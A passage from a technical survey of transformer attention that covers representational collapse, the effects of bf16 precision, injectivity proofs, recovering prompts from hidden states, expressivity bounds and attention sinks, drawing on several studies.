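| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.9996 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
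| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.99997 | 0.0007 | 0.22 |

Scaling the scores can keep the theorem's two sequences distinct. Suppose one ends in 0, 1 and the other in 0, 1, 1, and a head scores the second-to-last token 5 higher than the others. That token is 0 in the shorter sequence and 1 in the longer one. With ordinary softmax, the head's outputs for the two sequences converge as the text before these tokens gets longer. With scaled scores, the outputs stay almost 1 apart, even though the positional effect reaches back only one token and so satisfies the theorem's assumption about position.

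Scaling doesn't help if the prompt repeats a single token. In the opening example, suppose the start token has a fixed lead over the 1s. As $n$ grows, its weight tends to 0, one half or 1, depending on whether the lead is below, at or above the threshold. The weight converges in each case, so adding another 1 changes the output of this layer less and less.

Too much scaling does harm as well. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed the similarity of tokens within one sequence when the factor is $\gamma\log n$. In their simplest case, all tokens have length 1, every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, and queries, keys and values equal the tokens. A token's own term in the softmax sum is $n^\gamma$, while the other tokens together contribute about $n^{1+\rho\gamma}$. The two balance at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Without a skip connection,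 the cosine after one layer tends to

- 1 if $\gamma$ is below that value, so the tokens collapse,
- $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$ if $\gamma$ is equal to it, and
- $\rho$ if $\gamma$ is above it, because each token then attends only to itself.

For $\rho = 0.5$, the critical $\gamma$ is 2 and the cosine there is 0.8. Above that $\gamma$, the layer avoids collapse because nothing passes between tokens, but this also means it does nothing useful.

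The boundary isn't always logarithmic. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* places it at a scale of $\sqrt{\log n}$ for normally distributed scores, and *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) finds a similar rate. For keys drawn at random from a sphere in $d$ dimensions, *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains $n^{2/(d-1)}$, which is $\sqrt n$ in five dimensions. With more random keys, the highest-scoring few lie closer to the query and their scores are closer together, so separating them takes a larger scale factor.

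A formula by Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explains why these rates differ. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest one, counting the highest itself. If the highest score has no ties, the critical factor is of the order of

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

When attention scores are multiplied by $\beta$, a token whose score is $t$ below the highest gets $e^{-\beta t}$ times the top token's weight. Together, $N(t)$ such tokens can outweigh the top token unless $\beta$ exceeds $\log N(t)/t$. If all the other scores are below the highest by the same fixed amount, the required factor $\Lambda$ grows like $\log n$. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest score moves further above most of the others as $n$ grows, so a smaller factor is enough.

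Hayase and Karakida found no single best rate in practice either. On texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best when the factor grew roughly like $(\log n)^2$ or slightly faster. In a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned a factor for each length, the factor grew more like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Scaling seems to help models handle longer texts. Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and those with scaled attention scores could retrieve information from texts about ten times as long with reasonable accuracy. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that in a model combining two types of attention, scaling the scores by a constant factor improved retrieval from long texts, and using a factor that grew with position improved it further. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025),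 scaling alone was not enough on harder tasks. An attention function that can set weights to exactly zero reached 96.4 per cent accuracy at reversing sequences four times as long as those in training, while ordinary softmax scored 0 per cent. These experiments measure performance, not the distance between final vectors, so they don't show that the improvement comes from preventing representational collapse.

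Barbero and colleagues recommend sliding windows as another remedy, because limiting the number of visible tokens also limits dispersion. For a repeated token, however, windows can worsen the collapse. If all $L$ layers of a model with RoPE have windows of $w$ tokens, the last token can receive information from at most $L(w-1)$ places back. Once a run of identical tokens is longer than that, no information from the start token reaches the last token, and the final vector is exactly the same for every further repetition.

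### Measurements in Gemma 7B

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in the open model Gemma 7B. They gave it pairs of prompts in which one sequence of digits had an extra 1 at the end, and recorded the largest difference in any coordinate at the last layer. When they asked the model to count the digits in a string of 1s, the difference at about 50 digits was already close to machine precision, the smallest gap the number format can represent. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits before the final 1s were random. This fits the averaging example, in which the gap shrinks like $1/n^2$ for a repeated token and like $1/n$ for a mixed sequence.

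The vectors also converged when the task was to copy a string of 1s. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart at the lengths tested. This may be because an additional digit then changes how many digits follow the last comma, which a head can detect by attending only to nearby tokens. Under the theorem's assumptions, that head's attention would eventually disperse too, so commas can delay the collapse but not rule it out.

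## Finite precision and the proof that distinct prompts stay distinct

Two vectors that approach each other as prompts grow can become equal when a computer stores them with a fixed number of bits. Barbero and colleagues argue that lower precision makes this happen at shorter prompt lengths. The length at which it happens also depends on how the model represents the quantity that separates the prompts.

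### Two ways to store the same count

The 16-bit format bf16 has 8 significant binary digits. Between 1/2 and 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so between 256 and 512 it is 2. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256, so a running total of ones would never get past 256. Many systems avoid this by keeping running totals in a 32-bit format and rounding only the result, but the rounded result still has only 8 significant binary digits.

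With a start token of value 0 and $n$ further tokens of value 1, uniform attention outputs $n/(n+1)$, and adding another token of value 1 increases the output by $1/((n+1)(n+2))$. This increase first drops below the spacing of 1/256 between representable numbers at $n = 15$, but the outputs for consecutive values of $n$ first round to the same number at $n = 18$ and $n = 19$.

If the start token has value 1 and the others have value 0, the output is $1/(n+1)$. In exact arithmetic this carries the same information as $n/(n+1)$, because the two add up to 1. But bf16 numbers are closer together near zero, so the change in output from one count to the next stays larger than the spacing until $n = 180$. The first counts whose outputs round to the same bf16 number are 189 and 190.

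| Count | Counts stored as the same $n/(n+1)$ | Counts stored as the same $1/(n+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 only | 10 only |
| 18 | 18 and 19 | 18 only |
| 100 | 73 to 101 | 100 only |
| 190 | 170 to 510 | 189 and 190 |
| 1,000 | 511 and above | 996 to 1,003 |

A small number loses its finer precision when it is added to a much larger one. If a skip connection adds $1/(n+1)$ to a coordinate that already holds 1, the sum rounds to exactly 1 for every $n \ge 255$.

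With the 24 significant bits of the standard 32-bit format, the two thresholds rise from 15 to about 4,100 and from 180 to about 12 million. In general, distinguishing neighbouring counts near $n$ takes about $2\log_2 n$ significant bits in the form $n/(n+1)$ and about $\log_2 n$ in the form $1/(n+1)$.

### Why exact equality is exceptional

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, the map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective with probability 1, meaning that different prompts have different vectors. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

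The averaging example shows the idea. If a value weight $w$ multiplies the output, the outputs for $n$ and $n+1$ tokens differ by

$$\frac{w}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

This is zero only if $w = 0$, and a random draw from a continuous distribution hits exactly 0 with probability 0.

For a whole transformer, the proof treats the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two prompts as a real-analytic function of all the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Exponentials, divisions by non-zero numbers and the smooth nonlinearities GELU and SiLU are all real-analytic, and so are their combinations. The distance is therefore zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with volume zero, by the same property of analytic functions that Cirrincione's proof uses. This property fails for $\max(0, x)$, which is not analytic and is zero for every negative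 $x$ but not for positive $x$. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 language models and found analytic nonlinearities in all of them.

The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in an earlier token, one head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy its content to the last token. If the prompts repeat the same token a different number of times after a start token, the averaging head separates them.

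The proof that distinct prompts stay distinct fails for a model with RoPE and no start token. If two prompts repeat the same token a different number of times, the distance between their representations is zero for every choice of weights. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) states the theorem in a form that allows for this. At each layer, either no choice of weights keeps all prompts distinct, or almost every choice does.

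Training doesn't undo the result, because a gradient step can't map a region of positive volume into the set of exceptional weights. The factor by which a step locally changes volume is an analytic function of the weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere. It is therefore zero only on a set of volume zero, so the weights still have a density after the step.

Real training doesn't fully satisfy these assumptions. Von Strauss points out that they exclude gradient clipping and low-precision updates. A model with bf16 weights also has only finitely many possible weight settings, and a finite set has volume zero. A statement that is true for almost all weights could therefore still be false for every model that a computer can store.

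### Unequal but arbitrarily close

The injectivity theorem is compatible with representational collapse because it sets no minimum distance between vectors. It also covers only prompts up to a chosen length, while collapse happens as the length grows without limit.

Rounding can make nearly equal outputs exactly equal. If the head in the averaging example rounds its output to bf16, the outputs for 18 and 19 tokens are equal for every $w$ from 0.9999 to 1.0012. The proof can't rule out whole intervals of exceptions like this one because rounding is constant between its jumps and therefore not analytic.

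For long prompts, some collisions are unavoidable. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so in bf16 it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $2^{65{,}536}$ possible prompts of 3,863 tokens. Some of these prompts must share a final vector, whatever the weights, although they might not be prompts that anyone would write.

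Von Strauss gives a condition under which rounding keeps a particular set of prompts distinct. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between any two of their vectors, $d$ the number of coordinates and $\delta$ the spacing of the rounded values. The vectors stay distinct if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

If two vectors with $d$ coordinates are at least $m$ apart, they differ by at least $m/\sqrt d$ in some coordinate. When numbers are rounded to values spaced $\delta$ apart, two numbers that differ by more than $\delta$ never round to the same value, so the vectors stay distinct if $\delta < m/\sqrt d$. With 4,096 coordinates and $m = 1$, a spacing below 1/64 is enough. This condition assumes equal spacing, but the spacing of bf16 numbers grows with their size.

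### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts sampled from Wikipedia, other text collections and Python code. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found no equal last-token vectors in any model or layer. The smallest distance between these vectors in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini. In the first layer, the smallest distances were 0.001 and 0.014, respectively.

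They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. But the two prompts in each pair differ in their last token, which makes them easier to keep apart than the pairs in the collapse theorem.

Most of the closest pairs that the researchers inspected in the original sample were code snippets that differed only by extra newlines at the end, so one prompt was the beginning of the other, as in the collapse theorem. One such pair was 1.27 apart in Llama-3.1-8B, and another was 1.15 apart in Mistral 7B.

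Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss reports a collision test on long runs of a single token, where Barbero and colleagues found distances close to machine precision. In GPT-2, the smallest distance between prompts rose with length and then levelled off, and Nikolaou and colleagues infer from this that collisions are unlikely at any length. That inference is safe only for prompts like those in the sample, because two runs of the same token become more alike as both get longer, unlike two unrelated texts.

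Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters in bf16, on film reviews and web pages, and also found no two identical vectors. Von Strauss reports that the distance per differing token tended to shrink among the hardest pairs as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. But the pairs were random, so the two texts in each differed at almost every position. Dividing a roughly constant distance by a growing number of positions would give the same trend.

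Prompts with distinct final vectors can still produce the same answer. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, but in all three models tested, the final vectors were at least 3.49 apart.

### Quantising weights and quantising vectors

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Its effect on collisions depends on which numbers it changes. In the averaging example, rounding the output merges some counts, but rounding the value weight from 0.9 to 1 merges none, because any non-zero weight keeps different counts separate.

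Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models and found no collisions. The smallest distance between final vectors grew by a factor of 2.4 to 5.2 with 8-bit weights and 1.5 to 2.1 with 4-bit weights, so their statement that quantisation more than doubled this distance is fully supported only for 8-bit weights. The distances aren't adjusted for vector length, so part of the increase may be a change of scale.

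Von Strauss instead rounded the last-token vectors. With 8 bits per coordinate there were still no collisions, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The spacing between rounded values in each layer depended on that layer's largest coordinate. With 4 bits, any coordinate smaller than a fifteenth of that maximum became zero, so a few extreme values could erase much of the detail in the rest. Von Strauss mentions that finer scaling could reduce this loss. The experiment ran the model in bf16 and rounded the vectors only afterwards, so errors from this rounding couldn't build up from layer to layer.

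Barbero and colleagues warn about quantisation but didn't measure its effect themselves. Their warning concerns the precision of the vectors, so the tests with quantised weights don't contradict it.

### Recovering a prompt from its vectors

If prompts have distinct vectors, it should be possible to recover the text from the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm, SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors of all tokens at one layer. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. Once the algorithm has found the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed vector. For $T$ tokens, the number of trials is at most $T$ times the vocabulary size. The algorithm still finds the right tokens if errors in the vectors are smaller than half the smallest distance between the candidates'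 vectors.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. Trying them in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a continuous input vector until the model's output matches the target, and only then looks for a nearby vocabulary token. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates,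 but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84 per cent. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster.

Most of the errors involved common tokens such as "the" and "of", whose input vectors lie close to many others. When Słowikowski and Majewski fed a wrong token back into the model, the resulting vector differed clearly from the target, so the search had failed even though the vectors were distinct.

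Recovering the prompt from all the vectors is much easier than recovering it from the last one. If the prompt is a single token repeated, the number of vectors shows its length even if they are all identical. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### What fixed precision rules out

Research on expressivity is about what a transformer can compute for inputs of any length, given the best possible parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove that with fixed precision, an attention head can give non-zero weight to only a limited number of tokens. The attention weights sum to 1, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over enough tokens, each weight falls below the smallest positive number the format can represent and rounds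 to zero.

For bf16, the formula puts this limit at $2^{134}$ tokens, or about $10^{40}$, far more than any prompt contains. For an 8-bit format, the limit is only about 2,000. It depends mainly on the smallest positive number the format can hold, which is extremely small in bf16. But bf16 also has few significant digits, and this causes problems in much shorter prompts, as the merging of 18 and 19 shows.

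According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with fixed precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Deciding whether a long string contains more 1s than 0s is outside this class.

Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow in proportion to $\log n$. By the estimate above, keeping neighbouring counts apart also requires this growth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) places such log-precision transformers in TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits can also take majority votes. Merrill and Sabharwal tighten this bound to a logic that can express "at least half of the positions satisfy this condition". Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that a transformer can learn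 to count, even with enough precision.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines exactly what fixed-precision transformers can recognise if they have no positional encodings and each token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself. These models can check any condition built from statements of the form "an earlier token satisfies this". With such a condition, they can count occurrences only up to a fixed limit. For example, "at least two b's came earlier" means that there is an earlier b with another b before it, and each further b requires another nested statement. Two runs of one symbol that are both longer than the limit therefore get the same answer. The models can recognise less with the usual mask, which also lets tokens attend to themselves. Li and Cotterell leave the effect of RoPE to future work.

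They trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best runs reached 100 per cent accuracy on all five tasks that the theory allows, such as checking the first symbol. No run reached 100 per cent on any of the seven tasks that the theory excludes. The best run scored 64.8 per cent on checking the last symbol, and the best on deciding whether a count is even or odd scored 52.1 per cent. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, reached 100 per cent on all twelve tasks.

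The theory predicted which tasks would fail, but rounding probably didn't cause the failures. The models used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that the strings were short enough for a head to attend evenly to every earlier symbol. At 500 symbols, neighbouring counts still have different 32-bit values, even when a count $n$ is represented as $n/(n+1)$.

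## Attention to the first token as a limit on mixing

The collapse results describe attention that spreads over many tokens, but many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token. This token is usually a start marker with no meaning of its own. A token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning is called an *attention sink*.

In 2025, Barbero and colleagues proposed that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Their proposal makes three claims that need different evidence: that sinks reduce mixing, that models learn them for this reason, and that models need them.

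### How common sinks are

The usual measure is the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each and a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf 1\Big[\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}p^{(\ell,h)}_{i1}>\epsilon\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

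| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The paper's introduction describes the last figure as almost 80 per cent of the attention, but the figure is a share of heads. This share implies that the first token receives at least 62 per cent of all attention.

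A model can easily single out the first token. The causal mask lets that token attend only to itself, so it goes through the same transformations whatever text follows. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 per cent of vocabulary entries develop a few extremely large coordinates in their vectors when they come first. Normalisation then makes these vectors nearly identical, and many heads can learn to give the resulting vector a high score. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps in the same layer where that token's vector suddenly grows.

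Sinks can form without the extreme values, however. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra normalisation, its largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, but its sink rate barely changed, from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks in all models, because other models form them without at least one of the components GPT-2 uses.

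### How a sink leaves tokens unmixed

A common explanation of sinks, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) discusses, is that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing, and the skip connection passes the receiving token on nearly unchanged.

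Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

Suppose a start token is followed by token 2 at (4, 0) and token 3 at (0, 4), and the value vectors of tokens 2 and 3 equal the tokens. The table compares a head in which tokens 2 and 3 put no attention on the start token with one in which each puts 0.9 of its attention there. The results include the skip connection.

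| | No sink | Sink with value (0, 0) | Sink with value (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 3's weights on tokens 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Head's output for token 3 | (2, 2) | (0.2, 0.2) | (9.2, 9.2) |
| New token 2 | (8, 0) | (4.4, 0) | (13.4, 9) |
| New token 3 | (2, 6) | (0.2, 4.2) | (9.2, 13.2) |
| Cosine between them | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Shift in token 3 per unit shift in token 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

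If the sink's value vector is zero, the two tokens stay almost perpendicular, as they started. If it is large, the sink adds nearly the same vector to both, which makes them much more alike than ordinary averaging does. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of a sink, doing nothing and broadcasting shared content, and points out that attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

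Either sink makes token 3 ten times less sensitive to token 2, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the start token's value. This helps if token 2 is irrelevant to token 3, but if it is relevant, the reduction is over-squashing unless another head passes the information on.

### A sensitivity bound for several heads

Barbero and colleagues extended the earlier path bound to layers with several heads. The new bound has the same form, but the factor for a step from token $i$ to token $j$ now adds up the attention weights of all heads:

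$$\bar a_{ji}=\sum_h p^{(h)}_{ji}+\delta_{ji}.$$

The term $\delta_{ji}$ again stands for the skip connection. A factor of $C^L$ multiplies the sum over paths, where $C$ is an upper bound on how much one layer's weight matrices and MLP can amplify a change. As before, the bound treats the attention weights as fixed. The printed theorem divides $\delta_{ji}$ by the number of heads, which makes the skip connection too weak, but the proof adds this smaller term once per head, which gives the full $\delta_{ji}$.

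If every head gives a share $s$ of its attention to the first token, the factors $\bar a_{ji}$ from all other tokens to token $j$ add up to

$$1+H(1-s).$$

For 32 heads, the per-layer factor is 33 without a sink and 4.2 with $s = 0.9$. The bound multiplies these factors over all layers, so sinks make it far smaller in a deep network.

Barbero and colleagues predict from this that sinks will be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The upper bound grows with the number of layers and heads, but that doesn't show that the actual sensitivity grows. The bound doesn't support the prediction about length. Each head's weights sum to 1 however long the text is, so the bounds for all input tokens add up to $C^L(H+1)^L$, and the average per token falls as the text gets longer. The prediction about length has to depend on the separate finding that softmax attention disperses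 over long texts.

### Removing the start token

To see whether sinks reduce mixing in a real model, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. Without the start token, the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more, and the attention patterns became smoother. In a second test, they gave the model increasingly long sums. The final-layer deviation was larger with the start token than without it, and the gap widened as the prompts grew. They didn't adjust the deviation for vector length, so longer vectors may account for part of that gap.

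Removing the start token can also make a model's predictions much worse. The researchers trained models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with different rules for joining documents. When a start token had always come first in training, leaving it out afterwards cut the sink rate from 91 per cent to 0.05 per cent but raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token similarly, the change may have spread more widely partly because the model was working badly overall.

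Even when these small models were trained without a start token, 65 per cent of heads used whatever token came first as a sink. Stronger sinks also didn't go with better predictions. Two of the models whose tokens could attend only within their own document had the same error, 2.67, although the sink rate was 28 per cent in the one without start tokens and 91 per cent in the one with a fixed start token.

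### Model size and training length

The Llama 3.1 figures fit the prediction about size, but other differences between the models could also explain them. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, doubling the training data raised the sink rate from 46 to 63 per cent at the same model size, and the sink rate varied between 19 and 52 per cent when the learning rate was changed.

They also increased the number of heads from 8 to 32, which raised the sink rate from 37 to 46 per cent, as the bound would suggest. But when they kept the combined size of the heads constant, 512 small heads gave a sink rate of 11 per cent and 16 large ones gave 52 per cent, so the size of each head mattered more than the number of heads. Sun and colleagues attribute this to geometry, because a larger head has more room to separate the first token's key from all the others.

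The evidence on training length conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and the sink rate rose with text length until it levelled off. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

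| Positions that counted | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The first three rows don't necessarily contradict Barbero and colleagues, since the sink rate may already have levelled off at 256 tokens in these larger models. The other rows are harder to reconcile with their account. If long texts create the pressure to limit mixing, a model that learns only from positions with long contexts should have strong sinks. Instead, most of the sinks disappeared, and in two of the three cases perplexity did not increase.

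Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. A head can concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant text by giving its surplus attention to the first token. This also reduces mixing, but as a by-product of selecting useful information.

### Sinks and diagonal attention

A head can avoid mixing without a sink if each token attends only to itself. This is called diagonal attention because all the weight lies on the diagonal of the attention matrix. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) compares diagonal attention with sinks.

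They first asked when spreading attention makes tokens more alike, as measured by the average cosine. In the simplest case of their theorem, a head multiplies every vector by a number $w$ and the skip connection has strength 1. Moving from diagonal towards uniform attention raises the similarity if $w$ is positive and lowers it if $w$ is between −1 and 0, provided the tokens still point in broadly similar directions. The similarity falls in the second case because, as in the simplified model of Dovonon and colleagues, a negative value weight makes attention shrink what the tokens share more than it shrinks their differences.

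Few heads in the trained models that Súkeník and colleagues examined met the theorem's condition for making tokens less alike, while about half met the condition for making them more alike. Replacing the attention in Llama 3 8B with uniform attention substantially raised the average cosine similarity. This result supports the claim that concentrated attention limits mixing, and the experiment doesn't depend on removing the start token.

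The need to limit mixing doesn't explain why models concentrate on the first token, since diagonal attention, where each token attends to itself, would limit mixing too. In GPT-2 Medium, 6 per cent of heads put at least 40 per cent of their attention on the diagonal, compared with 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B and 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks are more common than diagonal attention because they need smaller weights, and training usually penalises large weights. For a start token and $T$ others, all at right angles to each other, they measure the size of a query-key matrix by the sum of its singular values. This sum is $\kappa\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and $\kappa(T+1)$ for diagonal attention, where $\kappa$ sets how sharp the attention is. With 99 tokens after the start, that is $10\kappa$ against $100\kappa$. Diagonal attention needs the larger matrix because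 it has to distinguish every token from every other, while a sink only has to distinguish one token from the rest.

They also trained single transformer blocks on a task in which some tokens copy their predecessor and the others receive no information from other tokens. Beyond 100 tokens, the cost of the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to the text length, while the cost of the sink solution hardly grew. The sink solution's advantage is less clear when a token's own value is a useful update, because diagonal attention then provides an update that the MLP would otherwise have to make.

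### Graphs without a first token

Graph transformers apply attention to the nodes of a graph, which has no natural first token. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) tested GRIT, which mixes nodes only through attention, on molecules of about 23 atoms. Bismuth counted an atom as a sink if it received more than 0.3 of a head's attention, and defined the sink rate as the largest share of heads in any one layer with the same sink. GRIT's sink rate was 0.09, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for three small language models on texts of 23 tokens.

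GRIT's low sink rate has more to do with its scoring function than with the missing first token. The function limits how much a long node vector can raise its attention score, whereas a dot product grows with the vector's length. Replacing only this function with a dot product raised the sink rate to 0.68. The change also made GRIT's predictions much worse, but the sink rates of two simplified models with almost identical errors also differed, at 0.21 with GRIT's scoring and 0.53 with dot products.

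Bismuth then gave the models an artificial node connected to every atom, much like a start token. GRIT's sink rate stayed at about 0.10. GraphGPS, a model with dot-product attention, had a sink rate of 0.56, but the sink was usually an atom rather than the new node.

GRIT's sink rate fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as the training graphs got larger, the opposite of what Barbero and colleagues found for text length. Part of the drop comes from the fixed threshold. But the attention on GRIT's most-attended node rose from 7 to 16 times an equal share.

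In all the study's ten-layer models trained on the small molecules, the deviation grew relative to the size of the token matrix from the first layer to the last. GRIT kept its nodes distinct with almost no sinks, so these networks apparently didn't need sinks to prevent collapse. The dot-product models formed them anyway. Bismuth doesn't rule out that sinks protect deeper graph transformers from collapse.

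### Models without sinks

For some tasks, softmax attention provably needs a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a task where a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. As the worst-case error of a single attention layer approaches zero, almost all the attention at non-trigger positions must go to the start token. Otherwise the layer could output zero only by giving ordinary tokens value vectors near zero, leaving nothing to average at the trigger. For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

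The result depends on attention weights that sum to 1. Ran-Milo shows that attention with ReLU in place of softmax solves the task exactly and gives no weight to the start token. Súkeník and colleagues prove a related result for softmax under different assumptions, including that the start token has a value of zero. Both results concern heads that must sometimes output nothing, and neither shows that a model needs sinks to keep its tokens distinct.

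Large language models can work without sinks if they have another way to switch off a head. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each coordinate of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the receiving token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, more than in control models that added at least as many parameters. The gate values averaged 0.12, so the gates blocked most of the heads' output.

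The gated models also performed better on texts beyond their training length. Before the researchers extended the context window, a gated model and an ungated one scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After they extended it to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one scored 31.7.

Sun and colleagues confirmed that the gate must respond to the current token vector. Such a gate lowered the sink rate from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent with almost no change in perplexity, while a gate with fixed learned values lowered it only to 42.2 per cent. They infer that sinks act as a makeshift gate. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) did not reproduce the effect of gating in models of about one million parameters, where changing the training objective removed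 almost all of the sink.

Good models therefore don't need sinks, but they may still need to limit mixing, since a closed gate also limits it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared the output of attention before and after the gate in a gated model with about a billion parameters. The gate raised the output's effective rank, meaning that a few shared patterns dominated it less. The comparison covers only this output, not how distinct the tokens are after the skip connection adds the output to them.

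## What the theory predicts about counting, and what models do

Softmax attention computes weighted averages, and an average doesn't reveal how many numbers went into it. A transformer can therefore count only if something else in the input, such as a start token, lets it infer the length. Even then, the collapse theorem implies that a model that answers immediately must miscount at some length. Language models sometimes miscount lists of only ten words, but collapse can't explain all of these errors, because researchers can often still recover the right number from the model's internal vectors.

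### Proportions instead of counts

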